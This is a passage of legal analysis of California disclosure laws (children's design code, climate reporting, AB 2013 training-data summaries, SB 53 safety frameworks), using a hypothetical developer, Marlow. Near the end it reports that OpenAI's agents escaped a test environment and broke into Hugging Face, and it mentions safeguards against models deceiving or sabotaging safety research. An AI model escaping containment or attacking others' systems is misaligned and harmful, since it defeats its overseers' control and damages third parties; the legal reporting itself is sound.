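The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), which the same three judges had issued 19 days earlier, concerned a duty to assess risk. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act applied to online services that children were likely to use. Before offering a new service, a company had to assess in writing whether the service could harm children. The statute listed eight topics, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether the algorithms could harm them, and whether the service used features designed to keep them online longer. The company then had to write a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks before children gained access. It also had to give its assessments to the attorney general on request, and the state would keep them confidential.

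NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the law. California argued that the assessments were incidental to its rules on children's data, and that nobody had to express a message because the reports were private. The judges rejected both arguments because the provision's main effect was to make companies write opinions, and because the 2021 case about charity donors had confirmed that the First Amendment can apply to statements that only the government will see.

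California suggested that a company could estimate how likely children were to see harmful material without deciding what was harmful. The judges tested this with the state's own example of a pupil who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material about them. Before the company can assess that risk, it has to decide which articles about eating disorders would hurt a child. People disagree about this, and some of the articles may help. The judges also thought the duty to reduce the risk turned companies into censors for the state.

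These opinions about other people's speech were not connected to a transaction, and none of the three *Bolger* factors appeared to apply, so the court used strict scrutiny. It assumed that protecting children was a compelling interest but reasoned that the state could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught parents to use them and enforced existing criminal laws. The reports' confidentiality also counted partly against the state, because secret reports do little to inform the public.

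A supporter of the law warned that the ruling would endanger similar assessments across the country. The judges disagreed, citing a California privacy rule that requires large companies to report how many requests they receive to delete or correct personal data. They suggested that the state could also require disclosures about specific data practices and product designs, provided it did not define them by reference to harmful content. They left open whether an assessment limited to addictive features or sensitive data would survive.

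In the passage most important for AI safety, the judges wrote that a duty to measure certain types of risk from a service and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". The duty in this case did create one because the risk was that children would see disfavoured speech. A later panel could disagree, since the judges wrote only "might not", but the passage gives a state a good argument that risk assessments are not suspect as a class.

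Marlow would reply that its model's dangerous help consists largely of words, so an assessment of biological risk is also a judgment about harmful content. The state can answer persuasively that there is no public debate about whether working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous, and that the assessment does not depend on anyone's political or moral opinions. Experts do disagree about how much a model adds to what a determined person could do anyway. A similar disagreement about glyphosate prevented California from relying on *Zauderer* but did not lead to strict scrutiny. However, the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to predictions of climate risk.

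### A valid notice in an invalid law

A disclosure duty can pass the speech test and still fall because a court strikes down the provisions around it. That happened in *Fresenius Medical Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 7 April 2026. The case concerned AB 290, a Californian law about the American Kidney Fund, a charity that helps dialysis patients pay for health insurance. Dialysis companies provide most of its money and earn more from patients with private insurance than from those on public programmes. The law capped what insurers paid to companies that donated, made the charity give insurers the names of patients it helped, and limited the conditions it could place on its help. It also required the charity to tell patients every year about all their insurance options.

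The court upheld the yearly notice under *Zauderer*. It found the list of insurance options factual and uncontroversial. *NIFLA* requires a disclosure to relate to the speaker's own services, and the court held that this one did because the charity subsidised premiums, although it did not sell insurance. The court thus applied the lenient test even though the notice went to people the charity was already helping and was not part of an advertisement. It did not settle whether the state's interest must be in preventing deception. It relied on that interest, but also cited the Berkeley phone case for the point that public health can be enough.

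The other three provisions failed because they burdened freedom of association. The court then applied California's severability test, which requires the valid part of a law to be separable in grammar, function and "volition", meaning that the legislature would have passed it alone. About 90 per cent of the dialysis companies' patients already had public insurance, so if a list of alternatives had any effect, it would move some of them to private plans, the opposite of what the legislature wanted. The judges conceded that this was partly speculation, but they struck down the notice with the rest.

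Unlike AB 290, SB 53 has a severability clause. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit repeated that such a clause normally leads California courts to preserve the valid part of a law. It does not guarantee that result, because the three conditions still apply. A legislature that includes a disclosure duty in a larger scheme can make the duty more likely to survive by recording why it would want the information even without the other provisions.

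The children's design law also lacked a severability clause, but it has fared better so far. After the 2024 ruling, the district court blocked the entire law a second time. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 2026), the same three Ninth Circuit judges left the risk assessments blocked and upheld an injunction against some vague rules on data use and manipulative design, but lifted the order against the law as a whole. NetChoice had not shown which businesses and activities the law covered, as a facial challenge requires. It had not needed that record to challenge the risk assessments in 2024, because every company had to answer the same objectionable question. The 90-day period for correcting violations had been available only to companies that completed the assessments, but the judges declined to assume that losing it invalidated the rest of the law.

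## Reporting facts and judging risks: the 2026 California cases

In 2026, federal courts ruled on three California disclosure laws, two about climate change and one about the data developers use to train AI models. The judges let the state require companies to disclose facts about their own operations or products, but not their views about their future risks. This distinction matters for any law that requires developers to report how dangerous their models are.

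### What the climate laws require

Governor Newsom signed both climate laws on 7 October 2023. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, wrote SB 253. It requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse-gas emissions every year to a state agency, which publishes the figures. The law borrows its categories from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary accounting standard:

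- Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as the diesel generators that Marlow keeps as a backup for its data centre.
- Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys. For Marlow, this would mostly be the power for training and running its models.
- Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from people and businesses that the company does not control. Marlow's would include the manufacture of its chips and its employees' commuting.

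Marlow can calculate its diesel emissions from its fuel bills. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so 100,000 litres release about 270 tonnes, and another accountant with the same bills would get the same answer. Marlow has no such records for its chips, so it would have to ask the manufacturer or apply an industry average.

Senator Henry Stern's SB 261 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so Marlow, with $800 million, would have to comply with it but not with SB 253. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675. Every two years, a company covered by SB 261 must publish a report on its climate-related financial risks and what it is doing about them. The risks include physical risks, such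 as floods, and transition risks, such as new laws.

The report has to follow the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an industry-led group that published a framework of about 100 pages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025) lists the framework's requirements. A company must explain how its directors and executives manage climate risks, set out its metrics and targets, and say how climate considerations affect its investments, research and executive pay. It must also carry out a scenario analysis, which models how the business would fare under hypothetical conditions. Marlow might have to predict its performance in a world that limits warming to 2°C. That prediction could depend on future electricity prices and on laws not yet passed.

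### The challenge

The Chamber and five other business and farming groups sued in 2024, arguing that the laws violated their right to free speech, that the federal Clean Air Act displaced them, and that they burdened interstate commerce. Judge Otis Wright, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, refused a preliminary injunction in August 2025. On the free-speech claim, the only one at issue in the appeal, he applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261 and the *Zauderer* test to SB 253.

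The groups asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend both laws during the appeal, and in November they also applied to the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2025) of 18 November suspended SB 261 and left SB 253 in force, without giving reasons. The groups then withdrew their Supreme Court application, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

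In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the risk reports "speculative, judgment-laden, and politically-charged speech". It quoted the legislative record to show that supporters wanted to embarrass companies and let the public know "who's green and who isn't". It also objected that the laws covered companies that had never spoken about climate change, that had no investors, or that sold nothing in California.

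The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2025), which supported the state, replied that a company could describe how heat, drought or rising seas might affect its business without giving an opinion on climate change. It argued that investors needed this information, and that the legislature had adopted methods that businesses had designed and many large companies already used. The Center therefore thought the risk reports qualified for review under *Zauderer* and would also satisfy *Central Hudson*.

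At the January 2026 hearing, the judges explored where to draw the line between standardised data and narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026).

### A company's own emissions

The Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026, one day before the first emissions reports were due. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the two-judge majority, which treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on decisions to invest in it. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the reports "function like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. The majority also noted that no company had to accept blame, call its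 emissions immoral or endorse the state's climate policy.

This comparison extends the commercial speech category. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit had accepted that product warnings are commercial because they give a buyer information about the terms of a transaction. An emissions report, by contrast, does not accompany a sale, and many of its readers will never buy the company's shares.

The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied. California asserted three interests. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court rejected the state's interest in preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. The court did not consider it inherently misleading for a company to lobby against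 climate laws while using green branding. But it accepted the other two interests, giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions, and found that the emissions reports directly advanced both.

The Chamber had argued that California could not rely on the aim of reducing emissions because it had earlier disclaimed that aim. The court still counted it in the law's favour and credited studies in which emissions fell after similar reporting became mandatory. An aim of changing conduct can defeat an agency's rule, as it did in the Nasdaq case, because an agency needs a statute that authorises its aim. California's legislature needed no such statute, and under speech law the evidence that reporting might change conduct helped it show that the law worked.

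The groups said that the state could have regulated more narrowly by covering only public companies or by producing its own emissions estimates. The majority rejected both suggestions, which is easier under intermediate scrutiny than under strict scrutiny.

### Emissions from suppliers and customers

The court reached the opposite result on Scope 3. It held that strict scrutiny applied because these reports concern the "diffuse third-party conduct" of suppliers, customers and others, and are too loosely connected to the company's own operations and dealings with investors to be commercial speech.

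Under this test, data quality became a serious problem for the state. Marlow would have to collect figures from its chip manufacturer and other suppliers or rely on averages and proxies. The court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the duty when California could encourage voluntary reporting or publish its own estimates. State estimates had not been a good enough alternative for Scopes 1 and 2, so the choice of test made a large difference. California had also submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

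The court's doubts about accuracy are reasonable, but its view that Scope 3 matters little to investors is harder to accept. Most of the emissions associated with a carmaker come from customers driving its cars. A new fuel tax or a ban on petrol engines would hurt the company because of those emissions, and an investor would learn little about that risk from figures for its factories. For such a company, the facts most relevant to a transaction may well concern other people's conduct.

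### Climate-risk reports

The majority found SB 261 likely unconstitutional as a whole. It reasoned that, to write the required reports, companies must predict uncertain conditions, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and decide how climate change ought to influence their business models and plans. The court called the answers "subjective ideological assessments", according to WilmerHale. The majority concluded that the reports were not commercial speech because companies had to express value-laden judgments about a politically contested subject within a framework the state prescribed.

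Applying strict scrutiny to SB 261, the court found that the state could have pursued its aim of informing investors by encouraging voluntary reports. It also found that the state had not shown the law would reduce emissions and could have regulated emissions directly.

Strict scrutiny compares burdens on speech, so an emissions limit counts as less restrictive than a reporting duty because it compels no speech, even though it could cost a company far more. The advice to limit emissions instead is of little use to a legislature that chose disclosure because it did not know which standard to set. It may also be hard for a state to follow. The same groups argued that federal clean-air law displaces even California's reporting duties, and they could make that argument at least as strongly against a rule limiting emissions from factories in other states.

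The court mentioned direct regulation as an alternative to SB 261, having already concluded that the disclosures the law requires are not commercial speech. Companies still had to report their own emissions, even though the state could have regulated emissions directly. A state that requires companies to disclose only facts with a clear commercial connection therefore does not have to prove that regulating their conduct would have failed.

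### Judge Bennett's dissent and the next steps

Judge Mark Bennett agreed with the result on Scope 3 and SB 261 but would have blocked the rest of SB 253 as well. According to National Law Review, he objected that a company's emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. Bennett had joined the Ninth Circuit's 2024 opinion in *X Corp.* (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, 2024). In that opinion, the court refused to treat information as commercial merely because customers would like to have it.

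His argument is strongest for a family-owned company that has no outside investors and does not plan to seek any, because the majority's comparison with product warnings makes little sense when there is nobody to warn. The comparison makes more sense for a company that regularly sells shares or borrows money, and a facial challenge looks at the law's applications together. The majority can also distinguish *X Corp.* on the ground that emissions figures do not reveal a company's opinions. But if usefulness to investors were enough on its own, a state could make companies publish almost any fact about themselves.

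The panel sent the case back to the district court to decide whether Scope 3 is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it isn't, the court may block the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duties too. SB 253 contains a severability clause, and the first year of reporting did not include Scope 3, so the remaining duties can operate alone. The groups could still argue that the legislature would not have wanted those duties without Scope 3, which often accounts for the largest share of a company's total emissions. That argument seems weaker than the one that succeeded against the dialysis notice in *Fresenius*, where the remaining duty might have worked against the legislature's purpose.

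The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction, so both sides can present more evidence to the district court. California could, for example, try to prove that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions. Any petition for rehearing was due by 23 November unless the court extended the deadline, and WilmerHale considered further review likely because the panel had split. A party ordinarily has 90 days from the judgment to petition the Supreme Court, which here means until early February 2027, or later if a party seeks rehearing first.

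### xAI and the data behind its models

Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that a developer's "high-level summary" of its datasets must address. They include:

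- the datasets' sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, which may be a range, and their types
- whether the data include personal information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer program generated
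- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law. It argued that California wanted to expose data that the state considered biased and thereby influence the viewpoints in xAI's models. It also made a separate claim about its trade secrets.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He relied on Ninth Circuit cases that had allowed compelled disclosures about an actual or potential transaction, even if the disclosure did not itself propose one. The summaries could help people decide which AI model to use or whose answers to trust, so he treated them as commercial speech. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and concluded that xAI was unlikely to win its speech claim.

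Bernal found nothing in the statute's wording to suggest that California wanted to change xAI's outputs. xAI had quoted a phrase about biased data, but it came from the California Labor Federation, a union organisation that supported the bill, not from a legislator. Bernal was less willing than the Fifth Circuit majority in the Nasdaq case to infer a hidden purpose from what a law's supporters had said.

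Most of AB 2013's topics cover facts that a developer can take from its records, but a few are more open to dispute. A developer that trained on billions of web pages may find it hard to say which contain protected material, and the answer may depend on a legal question. Explaining why it cleaned the data could be even more sensitive. Marlow could say that it removed duplicate pages without taking a political position, but if it removed what it regarded as hate speech, its explanation might resemble the policy reasons that the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp.* These difficulties may support an as-applied challenge to a particular demand more than a facial challenge to the whole list.

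The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, nine days after *Sanchez*, which gives California a useful precedent. A training-data summary describes a product that a customer is considering, so it is more closely connected to a transaction than an emissions report is. xAI could compare the owners of its datasets to the third parties in Scope 3, but the comparison is weak because xAI holds the data itself and does not need to estimate what somebody else did. xAI has a better argument from *X Corp.*, where the Ninth Circuit refused to treat speech as commercial just because customers were curious about it. California can reply that a summary of a model's data resembles a list of ingredients, whereas a company's definition of hate speech expresses an opinion.

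### Drawing the line

The two climate laws show that adopting an existing standard is not enough to make a disclosure factual. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol and the task force's framework both came from outside government, and companies used both voluntarily. The Protocol specifies how to calculate a figure, which removes most of the judgment, so two accountants with the same fuel bills should agree. The framework specifies only which questions to discuss, so two honest executives could give very different answers about how new laws would affect the same business.

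*Sanchez* also distinguishes a company's own conduct from that of others. A supplier's emissions last year are a historical fact, but that did not make a duty to report them commercial speech. The state therefore has to connect a required statement to the company's own business and to a transaction, even when the statement is factual.

#### A benchmark score

A score on a named biology test is a fact, but it depends on how Marlow runs the test. Suppose its new model answers 61 per cent of the questions correctly on its first attempt, and 78 per cent when it can search the internet and try each question ten times. If the law only requires developers to publish the score, Marlow can report the lower one.

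The state can remove most of this discretion by specifying the questions, the tools and the number of attempts. Marlow's duty would then resemble a duty to report its own emissions, and a court could treat the required report as commercial speech if customers or investors might use the score. Marlow could still say publicly that the test is a poor measure of danger.

#### The probability of misuse

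An estimate of how often people will misuse the model is much further from a fact. Suppose Marlow has to report how many successful biological attacks it expects its model to contribute to each year. It could multiply three numbers: how many people will try, the share of attempts in which the model gives real help, and the share of those that succeed.

| | Attempts per year | Model gives real help | Attack then succeeds | Expected attacks per year |
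|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 20 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Second analyst | 200 | 5% | 2% | 0.2 |

The first analyst expects one attack every 500 years and the second expects one every five. Marlow can test how often its safeguards fail, so it has some evidence for the 5 per cent figure. The other numbers depend on strangers' intentions and skills, and both analysts may have defensible reasons for their choices. *Sanchez* therefore gives Marlow two reasons to object to the estimate: it is a prediction, and it concerns third parties.

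The state's best answer is that Marlow's product creates the risk, so the estimate is closer to a product warning than to a report on a supplier. A warning about a medicine also describes future harm, although it normally rests on effects measured in earlier patients. The glyphosate decision, *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, limits this argument, since California could not use *Zauderer* there because experts disagreed. Judge Schroeder pointed out in dissent that the Supreme Court had given no guidance on compelled warnings in consumer protection and that the majority had relied on a decision about abortion. Her point has some merit, since people can disagree about a chemical's effects without disagreeing about morality. But it concerns speech that is already commercial, and *Sanchez* makes it harder for a state to show that a prediction is commercial speech.

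A state could avoid much of the problem by requiring Marlow to report only results it can measure. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get prohibited instructions and the model supplies them 50 times, Marlow can report those numbers and describe the test. Officials can then make their own assumptions about how many attackers there are.

#### A statement that the risk is acceptable

If Marlow has to declare that its model's remaining risk is acceptable, even perfect data would not settle whether it is. Two people could agree that the model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether its medical benefits justify releasing it, or whether a company may impose that risk on people who never consented to it. Of the three statements, this declaration most resembles the decisions about how a business ought to respond to climate change.

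California might argue that the declaration states a historical fact, since Marlow either did or did not judge the risk acceptable before release. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *X Corp.*, which makes this one difficult to sustain.

The state would do better to ask how Marlow's result compares with its own published threshold. If Marlow has said it will add safeguards to any model that scores above 70 per cent under specified conditions, it can report that the model scored 78 per cent and crossed the threshold. If it has said only that it will act on "significant" danger, it must first judge whether the score shows such danger.

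### Does every safety assessment mix the two?

The strongest criticism of the distinction is that no safety assessment consists only of facts. Someone has to choose a test, decide how hard to try to make the model fail and grade unclear answers. Even a company's emissions figures depend on decisions about what to count and which conversion factors to use. Judges can therefore let their view of a disclosure law decide whether they call the result a judgment, by emphasising those decisions, or a fact, by emphasising the final number.

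Critics can also point to financial accounts, in which a bank has to estimate how many of its loans won't be repaid. Investors would be worse informed if the bank reported only past defaults. Readers of safety reports need predictions too. Most of them can't tell how dangerous a model is from a score of 78 per cent on a biology test, so they need an expert's opinion on whether it could help a novice make a weapon. If the First Amendment lets the state demand only the score, developers may be able to withhold the most useful part of the assessment.

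The best reply is that a court can treat a statement as factual even if it involves some judgment, by asking how much of that judgment the law requires from the company itself. When a standard fixes the method in advance, the company applies choices that others have already made and does not have to defend them as its own. This explains why a court could treat calculated emissions as factual. Legislators can apply the same reasoning to a safety disclosure law by requiring companies to report the test conditions, the raw results and any departures from the method, and leaving officials or independent experts to interpret them.

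Financial accounts only partly fit this reply. Accounting rules limit how a bank estimates its losses, and auditors check the estimate, but it still involves a good deal of judgment. Courts accept this largely because the information is closely connected to the sale of securities, where the Supreme Court has long allowed government to regulate speech. There is no such history for safety reports addressed to the general public.

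*Sanchez* also leaves unclear how much judgment a state may compel. SB 261 combined predictions, values and a politically contested subject, and the court did not have to say which would be enough alone. If a state may not compel predictions outside a commercial setting, many assessments of AI risk are vulnerable. But if the political dispute was essential to the ruling, a technical forecast about biological weapons might escape strict scrutiny, because their danger is not politically contested. The Ninth Circuit's tentative remark in *NetChoice* about measuring certain risks supports this narrower reading but does not settle the question.

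Standardised reporting is also limited in practice because developers have no method for measuring dangerous capabilities that is as settled as the one for calculating emissions from burning diesel. If a state fixes a test too early, companies may train their models to do well on it, or a new model may be dangerous in a way that the test misses. Waiting for experts to agree would leave the state with fewer facts to demand while the technology is changing fastest.

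## How a published safety framework becomes binding

A state can hold a developer to rules the developer wrote, even if it can't make the developer predict harm. SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois laws list topics, and the developer writes and publishes its own rules on them. The developer is then liable if it breaks those rules or materially misleads the public about whether it follows them.

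The state doesn't have to prove that a model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. If Marlow's framework requires two senior managers to approve every release and only one approves a release, Marlow has broken the law even if the model is harmless.

The attorney general may have trouble finding out about a violation, since outsiders can't see who approved a release. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. In AGORA's copy of the Act, they may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Contractors lost their protection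 while the bill was in the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### Privacy policies and food-safety plans

The FTC has enforced companies' promises about personal data since the late 1990s. No general federal law requires a company to have a privacy policy, but the agency treats breaking one as a deceptive practice. In 2001 the drug maker Eli Lilly emailed 669 people who had signed up for medication reminders, many of them taking the antidepressant Prozac, and showed every recipient all the addresses. Lilly had promised to protect their privacy. The FTC alleged that this promise was deceptive because Lilly had not trained or supervised its staff well enough to keep it. The agency thus treated a general promise of privacy as a duty to have reasonable procedures for protecting it.

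Deception law doesn't apply to a company that promises nothing, which gives lawyers a reason to write policies that commit their clients to very little. California partly closed this gap in 2003 with its Online Privacy Protection Act. The Act requires operators of commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a policy on listed topics, and an operator violates it by breaking its own policy knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially. SB 53 has almost the same structure, but its duty to follow the published framework doesn't mention intent or negligence, so a court may have to decide whether an innocent mistake is a violation.

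Laws on food and industrial safety use a similar method, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguish rules that tell a firm which technology to use, rules that limit the harm it causes, and rules that require it to plan how it will control its own risks. They argue that planning rules work best when firms differ too much for one technical standard and the regulator can't easily measure the harm. Under the American rules for meat and seafood, for example, a processor identifies where contamination could occur, sets limits such as a cooking temperature, monitors them, and records what it does when a batch fails to meet a limit.

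Frontier AI meets the second condition well, because a regulator can't use catastrophes that haven't happened to measure a developer's safety. But officials supervise food plans much more closely than AI frameworks. Federal inspectors work inside meat plants and can challenge a plan that doesn't control an obvious hazard, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to approve or reject a framework. A 1989 Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required a certified planner to approve a factory's plan for using fewer of them, but the factory didn't have to carry out the plan. SB 53 does the reverse, requiring developers to follow their plans without requiring anyone to certify that the plans are adequate.

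### A broken promise at a $50 billion developer

Suppose Marlow has grown to $50 billion in annual revenue. Its framework says it will not release a model that scores above 70 per cent on a named biology test unless a filter for weapons questions is running. Its new model scores 78 per cent and the filter isn't ready, but Marlow releases the model anyway.

California could charge Marlow with failing to comply with its framework, using the framework, the test result and the release records as evidence. If Marlow had stated in its transparency report that it followed the framework, the state could add a charge of making a misleading statement. Marlow could defend itself against that charge by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, for instance because engineers had told managers that the filter was on. The state might also argue that the report was not compliant,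 because the report had to summarise the steps Marlow took under the framework. If Marlow had disclosed that the filter was missing, the state could probably bring only the charge of failing to comply with the framework.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count a continuing violation, so it is unclear how many times its $1 million cap would apply. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million cap, according to the committee's analysis. SB 53 leaves other remedies in place, so the state could also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The table compares the possible maximum penalties with Marlow's revenue.

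| What a court counts | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One breach of the framework | $1 million | 0.002% |
| The breach, a misleading statement and a defective report | $3 million | 0.006% |
| A separate breach on each of 90 days | $90 million | 0.18% |
| One unfair-competition violation for each of 1 million misled customers | $2.5 billion | 5% |

Marlow earns $1 million in under 11 minutes. If waiting a month for the filter would cost it 1 per cent of its annual revenue, or $500 million, breaking the promise is far cheaper than keeping it, even if Marlow is penalised for three violations. The penalty alone therefore gives a company of this size little reason to comply. Its managers may worry more about a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules, which customers, insurers and plaintiffs could use against it.

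The last row is a theoretical maximum. A judge would have to accept that the framework misled a million customers, though few of them are likely to have read it. The judge would also consider how serious the misconduct was before setting the amount. But the law has produced large penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The law also lets a court order a company to stop the misconduct, which SB 53's penalty section for developers does not.

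The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive promise, but it can put the company under an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating a 2012 privacy order.

### Weak promises and rewritten ones

A developer can avoid most of this liability by promising less. If Marlow had written that it "will consider appropriate safeguards" for models with dangerous biological capabilities, the state would have to prove that nobody at Marlow considered any. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so the adherence duty puts developers who make them at greater legal risk than developers who make vague ones.

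Developers can also change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its precautions increase with its models' capabilities. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

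This may not have been a change to a binding framework. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it described the scaling policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a separate document from its legally enforceable ones. California might reply that the label on the document shouldn't matter, because the statute defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. Even if a court rejected that argument, the ban on misleading statements would cover both documents.

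If the pause pledge had been part of a binding framework, SB 53 would still have let Anthropic remove it. The company would have had to publish a justification, but no official would have judged whether it was good enough. An amendment applies only to future conduct, so a developer that releases a model on Monday in breach of its framework can't cure the violation by amending the framework on Tuesday.

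Three other rules make it harder for Marlow to rewrite its framework quietly. A framework must cover how the developer updates it, so if Marlow's requires board approval for changes, an amendment without that approval breaks the framework. A false justification may also count as a misleading statement. If Marlow tells the public that new research made a safeguard unnecessary, but its emails show that the reason was a rival's launch, the state can sue over the explanation. And if Marlow leaves the old rules on its website while following weaker ones, it may mislead readers about how it manages risk.

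Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, told customers that it would not rent out their personal information without their consent. It later rented the information out anyway, then revised its policy to allow this. In 2004, the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair. That argument is harder to make against a developer that rewrites its safety framework, because a promise about future models usually doesn't induce anyone to hand over something that the company later misuses.

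There are good reasons to allow revisions. Researchers may discover that a test measures nothing useful or that a different safeguard works better, and a developer that could never relax a rule would probably adopt fewer rules. But competition puts the most pressure on a safety promise just when the promise is hardest to keep, and SB 53 lets a developer weaken the promise then, as long as it explains the change within a month. If the law required notice before a weaker rule took effect, Marlow would have to wait out the notice period before releasing the model.

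### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the adherence duty came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required.

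OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI did announce other precautions, including automated monitoring and restricted access to its model's advanced abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

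OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests.

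The Midas Project thought these tests could not settle the question, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

An outsider can't settle the factual dispute without knowing which safeguards OpenAI had running internally. The legal dispute is about who decides what a framework means. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. But they also hesitate to penalise someone under a rule that did not give fair notice, and OpenAI could argue that this applies even though it wrote the rule. If courts accepted any plausible reading a developer offered afterwards, the adherence duty would give developers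 a reason to write unclear frameworks.

The state has two further arguments based on the text of SB 53. The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failure to comply with a framework, so an honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI. The state could also argue that a clarification in a model's safety report was in substance a change to the framework, which would require OpenAI to publish a revised version with a justification.

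OpenAI has a reasonable policy argument. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as high-risk without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. If a cautious classification exposes a company to penalties, the next company may wait for conclusive evidence before it classifies a model as dangerous. But the card also says the classification was "activating the associated safeguards", so readers could fairly expect OpenAI to apply all of them.

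The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

#### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over different events. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

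California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community. It does not cite SB 53, though a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the claim of an unlawful business practice.

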